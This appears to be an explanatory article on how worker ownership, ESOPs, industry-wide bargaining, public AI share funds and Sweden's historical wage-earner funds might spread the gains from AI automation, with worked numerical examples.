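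Marjorie Kelly of the Democracy Collaborative argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that specialist funds should buy firms from retiring owners and convert them to worker ownership. Her group, which promotes worker ownership, helped launch three cooperatives in Cleveland, of which only one thrived. A fund it later helped create has bought and converted five firms. Kelly writes that 8.2 million workers could benefit if a tenth of businesses with owners over 55 became employee-owned. But by the article's figures, those businesses employ 32 million people, so a tenth of them would employ about 3.2 million.

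A firm that becomes employee-owned must pay its owners when they leave, and automation can make this expensive. In the earlier example, a system that saves $1 million a year raises the value of a fully ESOP-owned company by $5 million, or $50,000 for each of 100 accounts. If the system displaces 40 people and the plan pays them at the new share price, the company owes them $2 million for that increase alone, equal to two years of the system's savings. The company can spread the payments over many years, but it may need the cash just when it has to buy more technology.

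US accounting rules require private companies to describe this obligation but not to list it on their balance sheets, according to NCEO. That makes it hard to tell how many ESOPs end because of it. About 270 new ESOPs start each year, but the total has barely changed since 2015, so almost as many must close. Some close because the company fails, and others because it did well enough to attract a buyer.

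Levine suggests raising California's $1,000 limit and testing federal loans without a personal guarantee. He also favors umbrella groups that share services such as payroll and training among small cooperatives. He is less hopeful about the legislature's original idea of worker ownership for temporary workers. It may suit them poorly, because workers spread across many sites rarely form the close groups that cooperatives depend on.

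### When the gains go somewhere else

AI could remove one of these obstacles. A few people who rent AI by the month may need much less money to start a firm than the founders of a factory did. The number of US cooperatives in business support and consulting grew from 4 in 2012 to 54 in 2024, though no evidence links this growth to AI. But if an AI company owns the most valuable equipment these firms use, it can collect much of the profit.

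In the earlier example, the cooperative gains $400,000 a year if each of its 40 redeployed members adds $35,000. If the supplier raises the system's price from $1 million to $1.5 million, a conventional firm that dismisses the 40 workers still gains $500,000, but the cooperative would lose $100,000 by buying. A supplier that charges all its customers the same price might therefore set one that keeps cooperatives from buying.

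Competition between suppliers would lower the system's price for the cooperative's rivals too. If it cost only $200,000, they could all afford it, and they would probably pass most of the savings on to customers. The cooperative's members would benefit as customers, like everybody else. Workers can keep more of the gain in businesses that customers can't easily replace, such as ports and hospitals.

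Workers at companies that supply the technology are better placed to claim a share of the gains. Samsung averted a strike by promising employees 10.5 percent of the operating profit from its AI chip business, according to an article in Time. The deal doesn't help people elsewhere whose jobs the chips help to replace.

A new rival with few staff is an even bigger threat. The cooperative sells $7 million of goods a year and spends $2 million on everything except labor. Suppose a start-up makes the same goods and also has $2 million of these other costs, but pays ten employees $100,000 each and spends $1.5 million on AI. Its costs total $4.5 million, so it can sell the goods for $5 million and still make a profit. If the cooperative has to match that price, its 100 members earn $30,000 each instead of $50,000. Owning the cooperative gives them no claim on the start-up that is replacing it. A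 union contract has the same weakness, because it binds only the employers who sign it.

If the cooperative copied the start-up before prices fell, ten members would remain, each earning $350,000, and the other 90 would have nothing. Giving a firm to its workers spreads ownership widely when most income comes from labor, but much less when few people work there. Labor's share of US nonfarm business output fell from 65.8 percent in 1947 to 54.1 percent in early 2026, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*. That is still more than half, but an economy with little paid work would need another rule for choosing owners.

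The same article, by Delilah Rothenberg of the nonprofit Predistribution Initiative, proposes basing ownership on past work. Companies that run self-driving taxis would pay a suggested 15 percent of their fares into a trust that displaced drivers govern. Part of the money would provide income, and the rest would buy shares in the taxi companies and other investments. If the displaced drivers had each brought in $60,000 a year and the new taxis earned the same total, the trust would receive $9,000 a year per driver. Cities could require the payments as a condition of an operating permit. Riders might end up paying part of the cost, and the plan would not help people who would have become drivers later.

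### Will technology companies still give workers shares?

Many technology companies give employees shares without any law or union requiring it. *Shared capitalism at a crossroads* (2026) argues that they do so because people with specialized skills are scarce and can easily leave, taking valuable knowledge to a competitor. Shares that employees receive only after several years give them a reason to stay.

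According to the article, AI could weaken this reason in two ways. It might displace many workers and concentrate the rewards among a few at the top, or it might help less skilled people do the same work, which would reduce the extra pay experts can demand. In both cases, value shifts towards the owners of capital and the company has less need to share ownership widely, even though the second outcome sounds much better for ordinary workers. Suppose losing an engineer would cost a firm $150,000 in delays and retraining. A $100,000 share grant that keeps the engineer is then worth paying for. If AI lets a replacement learn the job in weeks and the cost of losing the engineer falls to $40,000, the grant costs more than it saves.

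The best reply is that companies also give shares to people they could replace. According to a Fortune article (2022) by supporters of employee share plans, the pump maker Ingersoll Rand introduced one for all 16,000 of its employees in 2020. In a 2024 survey cited by NCEO, 63 percent of public companies offered some form of equity to their general workforce, though some of these plans only let employees buy shares. If shares make ordinary employees work harder or stay longer, companies may keep offering them even when specialists are plentiful. ESOPs depend even less on scarce skills, since many exist because of tax law and retiring owners.

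The history of stock options supports both sides. The proportion of computer-services workers with options fell by nearly 70 percent between 2002 and 2010, according to the Center for American Progress. Programmers' skills didn't become plentiful in those years, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The technology stock crash had made many options worthless, and a new accounting rule required companies to count options as an expense. But the fall shows how quickly companies withdraw shares that no longer suit them. Fortune (2017) criticizes the view, common among executives, that only a few percent of employees affect profits enough to deserve shares. AI would make that view easier to defend. So the article's warning is persuasive for the voluntary grants that technology companies make to most of their staff, but less so for ESOPs.

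### Expanding ESOPs

Several proposals would extend ownership or bargaining beyond the firms that already have it.

| Route | Who benefits | Control or income | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ESOPs | Employees of companies with a plan | Mostly income | Decades of US experience, but little about automation |
| Industry-wide bargaining | Employees throughout an industry | Some control over terms, and higher pay | Wide coverage in parts of Europe, but little about AI |
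| Public funds that own AI shares | Anyone the law names, with or without a job | Income | Oil-financed funds in Alaska and Norway |
| Sweden's wage-earner funds | Workers as a group | Some shareholder votes | A weakened version, from 1984 to 1991 |

The ESOP Association (2026), a US trade body, wants to present ESOPs as "the AI workforce policy solution" and double the number of companies and employee owners within a decade. That would require much faster growth. New plans added about 57,000 active participants in 2023, and at that rate they would take almost 200 years to add another 11 million.

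Large public companies could increase the number of worker-owners much faster, since one new plan can cover tens of thousands of people. Blasi, the employee ownership researcher, thinks advocates have paid too much attention to majority ownership. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, he says a 3 percent ESOP at ExxonMobil can give the average employee several hundred thousand dollars of wealth. But ExxonMobil is far from typical. Employer stock in public companies' ESOPs averages only about $13,000 per participant, based on NCEO's totals. Plans that own a few percent of a company also give workers almost no influence over which jobs it automates.

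Supporters disagree about private equity firms, which usually buy companies to resell them within several years. Blasi welcomes plans that give workers part of the gain from such a sale. The ESOP Association's *ESOP Report* (2025) warns against proposals that could redefine ESOPs as short-term equity plans. A short-term plan would pay workers sooner but would give them no share of the gains from automation after the sale.

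Politicians of both parties support employee ownership but have spent little on it. Congress has funded the Labor Department's first grant program for employee ownership, according to The ESOP Association's *ESOP Report* (2026). The department's employee ownership initiative had only one full-time employee when it reported on its work, according to NCEO's *New DOL Report on Its Employee Ownership Initiative*. The proposed American Ownership and Resilience Act would address the shortage of finance (Helmer and Johnson, *Millions of business owners are about to retire*, 2026). These measures would not help people who have already lost their jobs.

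### Bargaining for a whole industry

Under industry-wide bargaining, one agreement sets terms for many employers, including some with few union members. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, finds that the share of workers covered by union agreements is high and stable only where unions bargain with several employers at once. Across OECD countries, that share fell from 47 percent in 1985 to 33.6 percent in 2024.

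US unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time, and federal law prevents states from creating their own bargaining systems for most private companies. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026), by Patrick Oakford, recommends that Congress let states create systems for bargaining with groups of employers over AI. It also considers industry standard boards, which bring workers and employers together to set minimum terms. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) argues that even high union membership is sometimes not enough without industry-wide agreements.

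The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026) backs the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. It says unions have already won protections against displacement, though nobody has measured how many jobs these have saved.

Under an industry-wide agreement, an employer doesn't lose business to a local rival who automates on cheaper terms, as it could under a single-firm contract. The agreement could also limit the demand spillover, which firms acting alone ignore. But a bad rule would apply across the industry, so if it blocked a productive system, customers would have no cheaper supplier to turn to, except perhaps abroad.

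A union agreement may also have little effect on a start-up with ten employees, because severance terms cost almost nothing to a firm with nobody to dismiss. A charge on each unit sold would still apply to such a firm. A similar charge on cargo once funded a guaranteed income for New York dockworkers.

Some unions may not want to lead this effort. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many US unions see reasons to back the AI industry. A union whose members gain from AI would want different terms in the same law than a union whose members lose their jobs to it.

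### Public funds that own AI shares

A public fund can pay people who have no job. Blasi, who co-wrote *The Citizen's Share*, a book about spreading ownership, proposes state funds and a national fund that would buy shares in AI companies, software and infrastructure. The funds would pay out dividends and some of the capital gains.

The money could come from state treasuries, bonds, donations from billionaires, interest-free federal loans or a tax on the AI industry's use of electricity, land and the internet. Blasi would also ask AI companies to give each state's fund options on 1 percent of their equity every year. If all 50 states asked separately, the companies would owe options on half their equity in a single year, so the states would have to share one claim.

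Payments would go first to retirees whose jobs AI had affected and then to workers near retirement, and young children would get accounts. Blasi would at first exclude workers with incomes in the top tenth and require recipients to help nonprofits each week. Officials would have to decide whose jobs AI had affected, which can be as hard to prove as it is when a casino worker claims severance.

The model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays each resident a dividend, usually between $1,000 and $3,000 a year. The fund is worth $85 billion, or about $115,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. A national fund of the same size per person would need about $39 trillion, which is more than the combined value of the six largest US technology companies, a little over $20 trillion.

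A smaller fund could still make substantial payments if it paid fewer people. If it owned a tenth of those six companies, its stake would be worth $2 trillion. Paying out 4 percent of that each year would give every American about $235, or five million displaced workers $16,000 each.

Such a fund would also be a kind of insurance against losing work to AI. If AI replaced a great deal of labor and its suppliers kept the profits, their shares would rise just when people most needed the income. The insurance would fail if competition passed the gains to customers instead, because jobs could disappear while AI shares stayed flat. People would be even worse off if the fund had borrowed to buy those shares and they fell.

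Rothenberg mainly objects that a central fund gives people modest payments without changing who holds power. Recipients would have no part in decisions about which jobs to automate. Blasi treats the plan as a way to spread capital income and says it involves neither nationalization nor public ownership. The plan would complement a works council or a union, which can influence automation decisions but has no way to pay the unemployed.

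Legislatures can also cut the dividends, and Blasi complains that Alaska's politicians have done so to close a budget gap. OpenAI, Senator Mark Kelly and the economist Simon Johnson are among those who have suggested similar funds for AI, but oil is an easier case. A state already owns the oil under its land, whereas it would have to get shares in AI companies by buying them, taxing the companies or demanding them.

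### Sweden's attempt to buy its companies for workers

Sweden tried something closer to worker control. In 1975, the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies give union-run funds new shares worth 20 percent of their profits each year. Swedish unions had held back wages in the most profitable firms to keep pay similar for similar work, which left extra profit for the owners. Meidner wanted workers to own the investments which that profit financed.

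The funds would have taken control gradually. A company earning 10 percent a year on its equity would issue new shares worth 2 percent of that equity annually. The outside owners' part would shrink by a factor of 1.02 each year and fall to half after about 35 years:

1 / 1.02³⁵ ≈ 0.5

At a profit rate of 20 percent, this would take about 18 years. The most profitable companies would pass to workers first, and the funds would keep their shares when individual workers left. The owners wouldn't have to put in savings, and the firm wouldn't have to buy out people it displaces, so the funds would solve two problems that AI creates for cooperatives.

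Business owners organized large protests, and many Social Democratic politicians also had doubts. Parliament passed a much weaker law in 1983. It created five regional funds to buy shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company. The returns supported the public pension system, so workers received no dividends directly. After a center-right coalition won the 1991 election, it abolished the funds and used much of the money to endow research foundations.

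Critics had warned that the funds would concentrate power in union leaders' hands and discourage investment. The weaker version was too small and too brief to test either prediction, and it never gave workers enough votes to influence automation. But it showed how hard such a policy is to keep, because the funds lasted less than a decade even though Sweden had one of the strongest labor movements in the world, with most employees in a union. An American version would start with unions that represent about one employee in nine.
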